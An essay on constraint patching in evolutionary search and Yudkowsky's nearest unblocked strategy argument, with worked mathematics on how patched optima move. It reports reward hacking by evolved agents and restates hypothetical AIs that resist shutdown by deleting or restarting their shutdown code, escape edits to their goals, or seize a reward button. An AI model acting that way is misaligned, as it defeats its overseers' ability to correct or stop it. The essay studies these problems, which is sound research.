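# Constraint patching in evolutionary search and the nearest unblocked strategy problem

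## Evolutionary search, exploits and ways of forbidding them

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for a good solution by making randomly changed copies of candidate solutions, scoring the copies, and using the high scorers to make the next round. Engineers use it when they can measure how good a design is but cannot calculate the best one directly. It has produced robot gaits, electronic circuits and optical lenses. It has also produced many candidates that score very well but are useless, because they earn the score in a way the experimenter didn't intend. Experimenters usually respond by forbidding the trick and running the search again.

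When an experimenter forbids an exploit and reruns the search, it is an open question whether the next run will produce a close variant of that exploit, a different exploit, or the intended solution. Writers on AI alignment expect a close variant, at least from a strong optimiser, and call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Evolutionary search is a way to check this expectation, because experimenters in the field have been forbidding exploits and rerunning their searches for more than thirty years.

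### The loop, and what it cannot see

An experimenter might want a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The robot's controller is a list of a dozen numbers that set how far and how fast each joint swings. The experimenter needs a fitness function, an automatic score used as a proxy for walking. Lehman, Clune and colleagues suggest in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that an intuitive choice is the distance the robot covers before it falls.

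The program starts with, say, a hundred random controllers. Most only make the robot twitch, but a few make it lurch forward a few centimetres. The program simulates each one, records the distance, keeps the best twenty and makes five copies of each, adding small random amounts to some of the numbers (mutation). Many versions also splice the lists of two parents together (crossover). The program then simulates the new controllers and repeats the process. A controller that lurched eight centimetres may have a descendant that manages eleven, and after some hundreds of rounds the lurch may have become a gait. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding. The comparison also fits because a breeder who mates the fastest horses doesn't need to know why they are fast.

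Nothing in that loop represents walking. Let f(x) be the score of candidate x, and u(x) be how well x serves the experimenter's purpose. The program computes only f, since u exists only in the experimenter's head. An exploit is a candidate with a high f and a low u. Selection treats it the same as a real success with the same f, and if the exploit scores slightly higher, it displaces the success. Running the search for longer does not help, because u never enters the calculation.

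Karl Sims encountered this in the early 1990s when he evolved creatures built of jointed blocks and scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for a short time. Some added a somersault to go further.

Exploits like this come up often partly because they are easy to reach. A falling tower needs only height, while walking requires several limbs to move in the right order. Ease of reach also matters when no cheating is involved. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of the robots got there by spinning in eccentric loops instead of steering in the textbook manner. They found that an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers produces spinning, and that the textbook design sits in a tiny part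 of it. The outcome of a search therefore depends on the scores, but also on how much of the space yields each behaviour and how far that region is from the current population. These last two factors also affect what the search finds after a patch removes the favoured behaviour.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a single agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, call the same thing reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

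### MAP-Elites

Conventional evolutionary search tends to converge on one or a few solutions, so the experimenter sees one exploit at a time. Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that behave differently from one another. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

The user supplies the fitness function f(x) and also a behaviour descriptor b(x), a short list of measured features. For the walking robot, b might give the fraction of time that each foot spends on the ground. The user cuts the range of each feature into intervals, and the combinations of intervals form a grid of cells, the archive. The program generates some random candidates, places each in the cell its descriptor picks out, and keeps only the best one per cell. It then repeats five steps:

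1. Choose an occupied cell at random and take its current best solution, the elite x.
2. Make a mutated copy, x′.
3. Run x′ in the simulator and record its fitness, f(x′).
4. Compute its descriptor, b(x′), and find the matching cell.
5. If that cell is empty, or if f(x′) is higher than the fitness of its occupant, put x′ there. Otherwise throw x′ away.

Solutions therefore compete only within their own cell. A slow crawl survives as long as nothing faster shares its cell, even if a gait elsewhere in the grid is ten times faster. A mutated copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so elites in one region can descend from elites in another. When the experimenter forbids the best-performing solution overall, the archive already holds alternatives.

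Mouret and Clune give two reasons why some cells stay empty. Either no possible candidate has that combination of features, or one exists and the search failed to find it. The grid looks the same in both cases. One team working with a six-legged robot used the ground contact of each foot as the descriptor, and wrongly assumed that the cell for zero contact on all six feet would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

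Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow walk as an unexpected but valid solution, while Dharna and colleagues group it with the exploits. Both readings are defensible. The team wanted gaits for a robot with broken legs, and an elbow walk is useful for that, though it would be worthless to someone studying footsteps. Because the label depends on the purpose, researchers have good reason to write the purpose down before the run.

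### Ways to impose a constraint

Suppose the experimenter now decides that the robot's torso must stay at least 40 centimetres above the ground. The standard form of a constraint is a function g that must not exceed zero, here g(x) = 40 − (lowest torso height of x). The total violation adds up the excesses over all the constraints:

v(x) = Σ max(0, gᵢ(x))

Any violation of a requirement that some quantity equal zero is added to the sum in the same way, with a small tolerance. A candidate is feasible if v(x) = 0 and infeasible otherwise. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions to minimise a cost. With the signs reversed to maximise a score, the common methods work as follows.

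**Discarding violators.** The search uses F(x) = f(x) if v(x) = 0, and F(x) = −∞ otherwise. Researchers call this the death penalty. It is the simplest method, but *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) describes it as slow and liable to stagnate, and *Real Evaluations Tractability using Continuous Goal-Directed Actions in Smart City Applications* (2024) notes that it fails outright if every candidate in a round is infeasible. If an exploit has already taken over the population, a patch that bans it can make every surviving candidate infeasible, and the experimenter may have to restart the search. A milder variant, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) include in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, pushes all violators far down the ranking but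 orders them by the size of the violation, so the search can still favor candidates that are closer to feasible.

**Subtracting a penalty** gives F(x) = f(x) − Σ rᵢvᵢ(x), where each coefficient rᵢ sets how much fitness a candidate loses per unit of violation of one constraint. Suppose the exploit scores 10 and drops the torso 20 centimetres below the limit, while the best walker that stays within the limit scores 6. The exploit still wins unless r exceeds (10 − 6)/20, or 0.2 points per centimetre. Huang and colleagues stress that good coefficients vary from problem to problem and are hard to find. Some methods adjust them during the run, raising a constraint's coefficient when too few candidates satisfy it.

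**Ranking feasible above infeasible.** Candidate x beats y if v(x) = 0 < v(y), or if both are feasible and f(x) > f(y), or if both are infeasible and v(x) < v(y). This needs no penalty coefficient, and selection still favors smaller violations when the whole population is infeasible. The drawback, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that an excellent candidate that barely violates the constraint ranks below any feasible one, however poor. A relaxed version treats every candidate with v(x) ≤ ε as feasible, so an experimenter who is trying to ban something would still be allowing violations of up to ε.

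The search can keep feasible and infeasible candidates in separate populations, selecting for high f(x) among the feasible ones and low v(x) among the infeasible ones. Parents breed only within their own population, but each child joins the population that matches its own feasibility, as Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) explain in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*. MAP-Elites can use the same method with two archives. The method probably favours close relatives of a banned exploit, because the exploit's descendants can survive just outside the permitted region and keep producing offspring that fall inside it.

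**Changing the simulator or the score.** The four methods above leave the simulated world and the original f unchanged, and they require a violation that a program can measure. A rule such as "Do not fall over on purpose" doesn't meet that requirement. Experimenters often replace f instead, or fix the simulated world in which the program computes it. Dharna and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by where the fault lies. A flawed reward calls for a new reward, while an environment with loopholes calls for bug fixes or for rules that nobody had thought to write down. They admit that the boundary is unclear. In one of their cases, simulated hide-and-seek players won by running away across an endless plain, and the researchers both walled in the plain and added a penalty for leaving it.

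A simulator rule can also act as an unintended ban. Many walking benchmarks end the trial when the torso drops below a set height, mainly to save computing time and stabilize learning. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this rule from a quality-diversity experiment with a humanoid, the humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips with its hands in the air.

### Narrow and broad patches

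A patch is any of these changes made to exclude an exploit the search has already found. A narrow patch excludes only that exploit or a small region around it. A broad patch removes the mechanism behind a whole family of exploits, which is the property of the score or the simulator that makes those exploits score highly.

Sims's patch blocked falling as a general strategy. He let each creature settle under gravity before timing began, so a tall body had no stored energy left to use. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune had a similar success with simulated animals that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, and the evolved networks ignored the items and just reversed their last response. Randomising the order removed the pattern that every version of the trick needed.

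Peter Krčah used a narrower patch when he was breeding creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into static towers. So he instead scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Lehman and colleagues report that the next winners carried a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before and looked like a great success, but the trick was apparent only from watching the creatures.

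Experimenters have to judge how broad a patch is before they rerun the search, based on what the patch removes. If they call a patch broad because no further exploit appeared, the claim that broad patches work becomes true by definition.

### Sorting the outcomes

After a patch and a rerun, the result falls under one of four headings.

| Outcome | What the search settles on | What an observer must establish |
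|---|---|---|
| Near redirection | Another exploit with the same mechanism | The new winner defeats the purpose, and a single change would disable both it and the old exploit |
| Far redirection | An exploit with a different mechanism | The new winner defeats the purpose, and still scores well when the old mechanism is gone |
| Closure | Solutions that serve the purpose | Direct inspection, or a test separate from the fitness function, confirms the intended behaviour |
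| No good solution found | Nothing that scores well | Scores stay low after a search at least as long as the one that found the exploit |

The score alone is enough to identify only the last row of the table. The other three rows require looking at the behaviour, and the first two also require explaining why it scores well. Whether two tricks count as the same depends on how specific that explanation is. Krčah's tower and his toppling pole are different tricks if the mechanisms are "standing still" and "falling", but the same trick if the mechanism is "a tall body gains height without jumping". The single-change test in the table offers a way to decide. A cap on body height would have stopped both, so the pole counts as near redirection.

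"No good solution found" is the weakest verdict because an empty MAP-Elites cell can mean either that the patch left no good solution or that the search missed one. Repeated runs from different random starts reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

Whether a patch seems to have worked also depends on when one checks. After the hide-and-seek researchers walled in their plain, the players spent several rounds inventing the kind of strategy the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading doorways with blocks and using ramps to get over walls. An observer who stopped there would have concluded that the exploits were over. With further training, the seekers learned to stand on a box and surf it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, because a quirk of the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

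## The argument that a forbidden strategy gives way to its nearest neighbour

The wall around the hide-and-seek plain seemed to have ended the exploits until further training turned up a new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that patches on strong optimisers will generally fail in this way. He also makes a more specific prediction, that the new exploit will closely resemble the old one. (The hide-and-seek players fit only the first part, since surfing on a box has little in common with running away across a plain.)

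Yudkowsky made the argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital was an intended successor to Wikipedia that closed in 2017, and LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, later took over its articles. Arbital's index, *By Editor*, lists the article under his name, and LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates his Arbital writing to about 2015–2017.

He starts from a system that ranks its options by some criterion and puts option X first. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty P that they think covers everything of that kind. The system's next choice may then be X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

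### The happiness example

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, where happiness means a certain kind of brain state. While the AI is weak, it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, its range of options widens, and it plans to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to give them cocaine instead. The programmers ban every drug on the official schedule, so it considers inventing one that isn't listed. They ban all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging, and later to pay humans to do it. When they ban those too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

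Once the programmers penalise persuasion, the AI goes back to the garbage and the problem seems solved. But it keeps getting smarter, until the programmers can no longer edit its goal against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers see each plan before the AI acts on it, and until the end the AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits. Patching still fails, because a penalty lowers the scores of the options it targets and leaves all other scores unchanged. Suppose heroin is worth 60 points, cocaine 58 and a good joke 5. A penalty that lowers heroin to −40 leaves cocaine at 58 and the joke at 5, so cocaine becomes the highest-scoring option.

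He also puts the pattern in symbols. The utility function Uᵢ is the AI's score for outcomes in round i, and it plays the part that the fitness function plays in evolutionary search. Each round then has four steps:

1. The AI finds Xᵢ, the option with the highest Uᵢ among those it can currently reach. The programmers consider Xᵢ bad.
2. They devise a penalty Pᵢ to exclude the bad options, which gives a new utility function, Uᵢ₊₁(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x).
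3. The AI settles on a new best option, Xᵢ*, which seems acceptable.
4. The AI's set of options widens. The option with the highest Uᵢ₊₁ is now Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ and differs from it by just enough to escape Pᵢ.

Anyone who inspects the system at step 3 will record closure. But the delay is not essential to the idea. In Yudkowsky's general statement, the next-best option may be X′ as soon as the programmers add the penalty, with no widening. He is making two predictions, one immediate and one delayed, and they need different experiments.

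Neither prediction requires the AI to have a preference for drugs. In an earlier draft, preserved in LessWrong's edit history as "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", Yudkowsky writes that the AI "is not secretly an evil genie". The programmers have removed the options it ranked highest, and the highest-ranking option left happens to be a neighbour of the ones they removed. Evolutionary search is a reasonable comparison partly because selection has no intentions.

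When X is forbidden, a maximiser moves to the highest-ranking option left, which is the nearest permitted neighbour only if options resembling X score about as well as X does. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the AI was attempting the bad behaviour because it scored well, so other behaviours close to it probably score well too. This is plausible for heroin and cocaine, which both produce the brain state in question, but false for the combination of a safe, where changing one digit leaves the door shut. How well the argument applies to a problem depends on which case it more closely resembles.

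### Three conditions

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every ban leads to a near neighbour. He lists three preconditions.

The argument applies only if the system is searching for something that more than one strategy can deliver. His main case is an agent that chooses actions by their consequences. If X leads to goal G and someone blocks X, a similar X′ may also lead to G. He allows other kinds of search, provided they can find an X′ that meets the criterion that first favoured X. The evolutionary loop qualifies because the program scores each new candidate with the same function, regardless of what the experimenter has banned.

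The search must also take place in a rich domain. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines this relative to human intelligence. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and they cannot easily prove from the domain's known rules that some event or goal is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe, as a pure logical game, is not a rich domain. If a player's utility function penalises the centre square, the programmers can check the whole game and confirm that no other square works strategically almost like the centre while escaping their definition of "centre". Nobody can do this for "administer heroin", because chemistry and human society offer too many substitutes.

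The definition comes with a spectrum from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, the internet and the real world. A game played in the real world is much richer than its logical version. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that include bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, and switching the pieces while they look away.

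A physics simulator is an intermediate case. Its code is finite and readable, yet the builders of the hide-and-seek world did not foresee box surfing. Most evolutionary experiments easily satisfy the first half of the definition, and they satisfy the second half more often than the experimenters expect. A very small simulated world might satisfy neither, so an experimenter could check every neighbour of a banned solution, as in tic-tac-toe.

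Finally, the programmers must lack an exact specification of what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify all the winning moves, but a program can identify checkmate exactly, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play. Yudkowsky also considers a very early and incompetent chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it might well move the queen to the left edge for the same strange reasons. From outside this looks just like the heroin case, but a better search would fix the chess program, which already has the right goal, while making the happiness AI worse because its goal is wrong. Experimenters who see a near variant of an exploit therefore have some reason to check whether it really scores well or whether the search has got stuck.

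Yudkowsky argues that programmers can't write the specification because human concepts compress a great deal. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it picks out has an extremely complicated shape. The instruction "do X, only not weird low-value X" is also more complicated than it sounds, because "low-value" stands for everything people care about. An AI that keeps returning weird versions of X may seem perverse to someone who overlooks this complexity. If the programmers could encode everything people care about, they would need no patches. Otherwise, a few penalties or labelled examples are unlikely to cover every way in which an outcome can be bad.

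This condition probably holds less firmly in evolutionary experiments. "Walk without falling over" is a much simpler goal than "make people happy", and Sims got rid of falling as a strategy with one change to his simulator.

Yudkowsky cites the behaviour of people and companies as evidence that the pattern occurs in practice. When a government outlaws a profitable strategy, he writes, those who expect no penalty for obeying the letter of the law rather than its spirit very often move to a strategy that barely complies. He gives no specific example, and he concedes that law-abiding humans are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. People and companies also plan ahead, read the statute and take legal advice, so their behaviour is better evidence about capable agents than about blind search.

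### Patch resistance, and permitting instead of forbidding

Yudkowsky calls a problem "patch-resistant" if he thinks that most simple solutions will make it reappear somewhere else. Arbital's *Patch resistance* attributes this to the complexity of value and to instrumental convergence, the tendency of some strategies to be useful for almost any goal.

Avoiding shutdown is such a strategy. In his example, programmers write a shutdown function for an AI that can modify its own code. The AI deletes the function because staying on lets it achieve more of its goal. When the programmers penalise deleting or disabling the function, the AI writes another one that restarts it after the shutdown completes. When they penalise operating after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is technically off. In the terms used for evolutionary search, these are narrow patches,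 because each blocks one way of staying active without removing the underlying mechanism, which is the advantage of staying active.

According to an earlier revision on LessWrong, the label is relative to the state of the art, so it doesn't mean that a problem is unsolvable. Someone who applies it to nearest unblocked strategies may believe that a goal system covering everything people value is possible and would remove most of the trouble, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

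Yudkowsky takes his precedent from AI researchers' past attempts to express everyday reasoning in formal logic. A ringing alarm, for example, suggests a burglar, unless one learns that there was an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Researchers wrote increasingly intricate rules for such exceptions but never covered them all. Causal models, which represent what causes what, later handled all such cases compactly. The precedent is hopeful as well as cautionary, because the patching stopped once someone found the right structure.

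He also ties patch resistance to growing capability, arguing that whatever programmers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break badly at a much higher one. Arbital's *Context disaster* asks how shocked people should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if an AI that behaves well during development behaves badly once it is optimising the real world. People who expect alignment to be difficult would answer about 1.

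His practical advice is to permit known-good strategies instead of forbidding known-bad ones. With a blacklist B, the AI may choose any strategy in the set of possible strategies S that is not in B, so the permitted set grows as the AI becomes more capable and S expands. With a whitelist W, the AI may choose only strategies in W, however large S becomes.

Someone still has to draw the whitelist's boundaries. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses the example of an AI that has to make a safe burrito. An AI shown a burrito poisoned with botulinum and labelled as bad may not learn to avoid ricin, and one shown examples of both may not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. The article proposes showing the AI good burritos and having it stay close to them, so that nobody needs to think of every poison.

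Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, was sceptical (Christiano, 2016). He felt hopeless about relying on the AI to extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as its designers intend. But if a burrito is defined as whatever some checking process would accept given enough time, he thought that an AI that can recognise a definite burrito already has a reason to make one, and that designers need no special machinery for caution.

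Whitelisting has another drawback in evolutionary search, which people often use to find designs nobody has thought of. If an experimenter had permitted only familiar gaits, they would never have seen the six-legged robot walk on its elbows.

### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano also replied on the original article's page. He found the concern basically sensible but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise X and rule out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to reject giving an AI any explicit, directly defined goal. He suggested that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may only mean that sophisticated systems won't work like that. He was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

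Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether the advanced systems that matter will choose actions by their consequences, or maximize anything over a rich space. He thought they would. He expected Christiano to answer that approval agents, which choose whatever an overseer would approve of most, do neither, but he was willing to bet that they would turn out to do one or the other once someone worked out the design in more detail. He also said he would edit the article to state when the problem arises, in terms that match the three preconditions.

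The question is therefore whether replacing the explicit goal stops the agent from maximising or only changes what it maximises. If an approval agent searches hard for whatever its overseer will rate highly, the overseer's rating is a new score, and the search can find outcomes that earn a high rating without deserving it. If the agent doesn't search that hard, the argument's first condition isn't met. Christiano did not regard the replacement as easy. In a later exchange, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he called the difficulties Yudkowsky raised for his approach legitimate. Among those he listed was "X-and-only-X", the problem of getting a system to do what its designers want and nothing else.

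His prediction about designers has not held up completely. A commenter on Armstrong's post observes that chatbot builders very often use crude patches, such as a rule never to use a certain word. But the commenter also thinks they know their systems well enough to tell when to patch and when to fix the underlying model, which is closer to Christiano's view of them.

The objection has little force for evolutionary search, because experimenters in that field do maximise a score minus a penalty. Their work provides many examples of the design that Christiano considers doomed. If he is right, those examples show how such designs behave but are less useful for predicting how AI will behave.

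### Learning the rule behind the patches

Armstrong proposes that an AI treat its patches as evidence and infer what they have in common, instead of obeying them literally. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red, then mauve-turquoise, then black with cloisonné enamel. From this list, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong notes that some inference is unavoidable anyway, because even the rule about white vases has to cover all times, places and kinds of lighting.

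He then gives a harder list: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, and don't obey orders from a drunk human. He would want an AI to use patches like these to infer a very different rule, such as "Don't imprison small children." He doesn't claim to know whether any set of examples is rich enough for that. He also worries that the AI might learn "Manipulate the human" instead, since every patch records something humans objected to.

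One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn the simplest function that fits the data. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white, blue or red vases", so the loophole is harder for a network to learn. Someone replied in the same thread that this helps only when the bad rule is the more complicated one. If people hand out reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest hypothesis that fits, and an AI that believes this has a reason to seize the button. People can't tell from a list of patches whether the intended rule is the simpler one.

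Another commenter thought the vase example unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other vases, and an AI of human ability should do as well. Armstrong answered that he had chosen the patches to illustrate the point. The comparison with the child also assumes what is in dispute, because a child already shares most of his grandfather's ideas about what matters in a shop. Another reader gave a real example of repeated patching, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko in a naval wargame.

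Armstrong later commented under the post that he no longer really agreed with it, but he kept working on the underlying question. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his attempts to have an AI extend a concept sensibly to unfamiliar situations, such as deciding whether a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread contains a hot dog.

A conventional evolutionary search cannot generalise from a list of patches, so the experimenter must do it by noticing what several exploits share and replacing the narrow patches with a broad one. Experiments on such a search can show whether a good generalisation works once someone has found it, but testing whether AI models can find one themselves requires experiments on those models.

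### The claims that evolutionary search can test

Four of Yudkowsky's claims have counterparts that an experimenter can check by patching a search and running it again.

1. *The next optimum resembles the forbidden one.* This is near redirection, and far redirection, closure or a lack of good solutions would count against it. As with Krčah's tower and pole, the verdict depends on how one describes the mechanism, so the experimenter has to fix the description before the rerun. If the mechanism in the happiness story is "producing the brain state directly", every plan from heroin to altered brains uses it. If the mechanism is "administering a drug", the altered brains are something new.
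2. *The next optimum is about as bad.* A close variant may be harmless. A robot that used to slide along on its belly might, under a rule about torso height, settle into an ugly but serviceable crouching walk.
3. *The problem recurs after each patch.* One patch and one rerun can't establish this. The experimenter needs a series, and should report how many patches it took to reach closure, if the search ever reached it.
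4. *The problem returns when search power grows.* Here the experimenter starts from a patched search that has produced acceptable solutions, then reruns it with more rounds, a larger population, or an encoding that permits more complicated candidates. More rounds and a larger population explore the same space more thoroughly, while a new encoding enlarges the space. Yudkowsky's "widening" covers both, since a smarter AI can think of options that were available all along.

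Yudkowsky says that the next-best option "may be" a close variant, so one case can't settle whether he is right, whether the patch ends the exploit or a near variant replaces it. Testing his claim requires knowing how often each outcome occurs, under which conditions, and over how many independent runs. Evolutionary search can also turn to near variants for a reason that isn't in his argument. Mutation makes small changes to existing candidates, so a population full of one exploit reaches its close variants first, even when a better and quite different solution exists elsewhere. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can restart the patched search from random candidates. If near variants still win, it is probably because of their scores.

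Such experiments can't test other parts of the argument. An evolved walking controller cannot deceive the experimenter about its goals or resist an edit to the fitness function, so its behaviour is no evidence about the end of the happiness story, where the programmers lose control. The shutdown example likewise needs an agent that understands it can be switched off. Evolutionary results also can't settle the disagreement with Christiano over whether future designers will build explicit maximisers. The experiments don't capture the complexity of human value either, because an experimenter who wants a robot to walk can state that goal in a sentence and check it by watching. Patches could work every time for such a goal and still fail for one like human happiness.

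## What mathematics predicts when the best solution is forbidden

Yudkowsky's first claim, that the next optimum resembles the forbidden one, depends on how the score varies between candidates. If the score changes smoothly from one candidate to the next, the claim has a short proof, and an experimenter can then calculate how many patches they will need. If the exploit is an isolated spike in the score, the same calculation predicts that one patch will be enough.

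The mathematics defines nearness as the distance between candidates, such as the difference between two controllers' lists of numbers. Near redirection instead refers to candidates that share a mechanism, as those on the same smooth hill of scores usually do.

### Why the next-best point lies on the edge

The score can be pictured as a landscape in which each candidate is a location and its score is the height of the ground. The exploit sits on top of a hill, and the experimenter forbids every candidate closer than some distance r to the top. If the ground has no sudden jumps and the hill has no second peak or flat stretches, the highest permitted point on the hill is exactly r from the top, on the edge of the forbidden region.

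To see why, suppose that the highest permitted point y were somewhere else on the slope, farther than r from the top. Every point in a small area around y would also be permitted, so none of them could be higher than y. That would make y a peak, but the hill has only one peak, and it is forbidden. The only other place y could be is the foot of the hill, which is ruled out as long as some point on the edge of the forbidden area is higher.

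The argument works in any number of dimensions and for lopsided hills, where the new optimum lies on the side with the gentlest slope. It implies that solutions will barely comply with the rule. For example, if a robot scores better the lower it carries its torso, a rule that the torso must stay at least 40 centimetres high will produce a torso at 40 centimetres.

Schoenauer and Michalewicz observe in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility* that the best solution to a constrained problem very often lies on the boundary of the feasible region, and *Boundary Operators for Constrained Parameter Optimization* calls this a common situation. They therefore built mutation and crossover operators that keep the search on the boundary. In one test, the goal was to maximise a bumpy function of 20 numbers whose product had to be at least 0.75. An earlier evolutionary search with penalties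 had reached a function value of about 0.76 after 20,000 evaluations. Their search considered only points whose product was exactly 0.75, and it reached 0.80 in every run. But it ran for up to 4,000 rounds of 30 candidates, so some of the improvement may come from extra computing. The constraint also was not placed around a previous best solution. When an experimenter forbids the area around a peak, the function rises towards that area on every side, so the best allowed solution nearby lies on its edge.

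The search moves to a distant peak if that peak is higher than every point on the patch's edge. Let Δ be the difference in height between the exploit and the best peak elsewhere. As the patch widens, its edge moves down the hill, and the search leaves the hill once every point on the edge is more than Δ below the exploit. The other peak could be the intended solution or a different exploit, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

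### A worked example

Suppose that each candidate is a single number x. An exploit at x = 2 scores 10, the intended solution at x = 8 scores 7, and both scores fall off with the square of the distance:

f(x) = max(10 − (x − 2)², 7 − (x − 8)²)

The two curves cross at x = 5.25, at the bottom of a valley. On the exploit's side, a candidate scores higher than the intended solution when 10 − (x − 2)² > 7, that is, when x is within √3 (about 1.73) of the exploit.

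The experimenter's search always returns the highest permitted point. After each run, the experimenter forbids all points closer than 0.5 to the exploit it just found. When two points tie, the table lists the one with the larger x first.

| Run | Best permitted x | Score | Strip that the experimenter then forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 9.75 | 1 to 2 |
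| 4 | 3 | 9 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7.75 | 3 to 4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 0 to 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | none |

The experimenter needs seven patches. After each of the first six, the search finds a point on the edge of the forbidden area. After the seventh, the best points left on the exploit's hill, x = 0 and x = 4, score only 6, so the search jumps to the intended solution.

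A single patch around x = 2 would have had the same effect with any radius between √3 and 6. At exactly √3, the edge of the patch ties with the intended solution at a score of 7, and at 6 the patch reaches the intended solution itself at x = 8. An experimenter who knew the shape of the hill could safely have chosen a wide patch, but someone who has seen only one exploit doesn't know how wide its hill is.

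Much of the patching is wasted because the patches overlap. The exploit's winning region is 3.46 units wide and each patch is 1 unit wide, so four well-placed patches could cover it. But the experimenter centres each new patch on the edge of the forbidden area, so half of it usually covers ground that is already forbidden. In general, covering a one-dimensional winning region of radius w with patches of radius r takes 2⌈w/r⌉ − 1 rounds, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Patches of radius 0.1 would take 35 rounds.

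### More dimensions

Real candidates are usually lists of many numbers. Suppose each is a list of d numbers, with the exploit and the intended solution still 6 apart and the scores still falling with the square of the straight-line distance. The points that beat the intended solution now fill a ball of radius √3, and each patch removes a ball of radius 0.5. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so the experimenter needs at least

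(√3 / 0.5)^d = 12^(d/2)

patches. That is 12 for two dimensions and 248,832 for ten. The walking robot described earlier had a controller of a dozen numbers, which would give 2,985,984.

Even these figures are too low, because balls can't fill a space without overlapping. *Covering spheres with spheres* constructs a covering in which, for large d, the average point lies inside about (d ln d)/2 balls. This is half the figure from the classical bound, but it still grows faster than the number of dimensions, even when all the patches are planned in advance.

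The number of exploits also has an upper limit. Each new exploit lies at least 0.5 from all earlier ones, because the patches exclude anything closer. Balls of radius 0.25 around the exploits therefore never overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius √3 + 0.25. Comparing volumes gives at most (4√3 + 1)^d exploits, or about 7.93^d. That is seven in one dimension (the number in the table), 62 in two, and about 980 million in ten. Patching does eventually end on a fixed landscape, unlike in the happiness story, where the AI's options keep widening. But in ten dimensions the limit is too high for this difference to matter in practice.

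The top score is also a poor guide to progress. In ten dimensions, the experimenter has to make at least 1,024 patches before the best exploit scores less than 9 out of 10, because it takes at least that many balls of radius 0.5 to cover a ball of radius 1. After a hundred patches, the top score would have fallen by less than one point.

These numbers assume that the experimenter forbids small balls in the full space of controllers. If the exploit depends only on how low the torso gets, the experimenter can limit torso height instead. That limit removes a slab that extends through all the other dimensions, so the count is the same as in the one-dimensional example, however many parameters the controller has. An explanation of the exploit is therefore more useful than a list of its instances.

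### The isolated bug

Now replace the exploit's broad hill with a narrow spike:

f(x) = max(10 − 1000(x − 2)², 7 − (x − 8)²)

The exploit still scores 10, but it beats the intended solution only within 0.055 of x = 2. The same patch, with a radius of 0.5, removes every point where the exploit wins. The best score on the patch's edge is −23.25, and the next run returns x = 8. One patch is enough in any number of dimensions, because a ball of radius 0.5 always contains a ball of radius 0.055 with the same center. A simulator fault that occurs only at one exact setting would behave like this, as would the combination of a safe.

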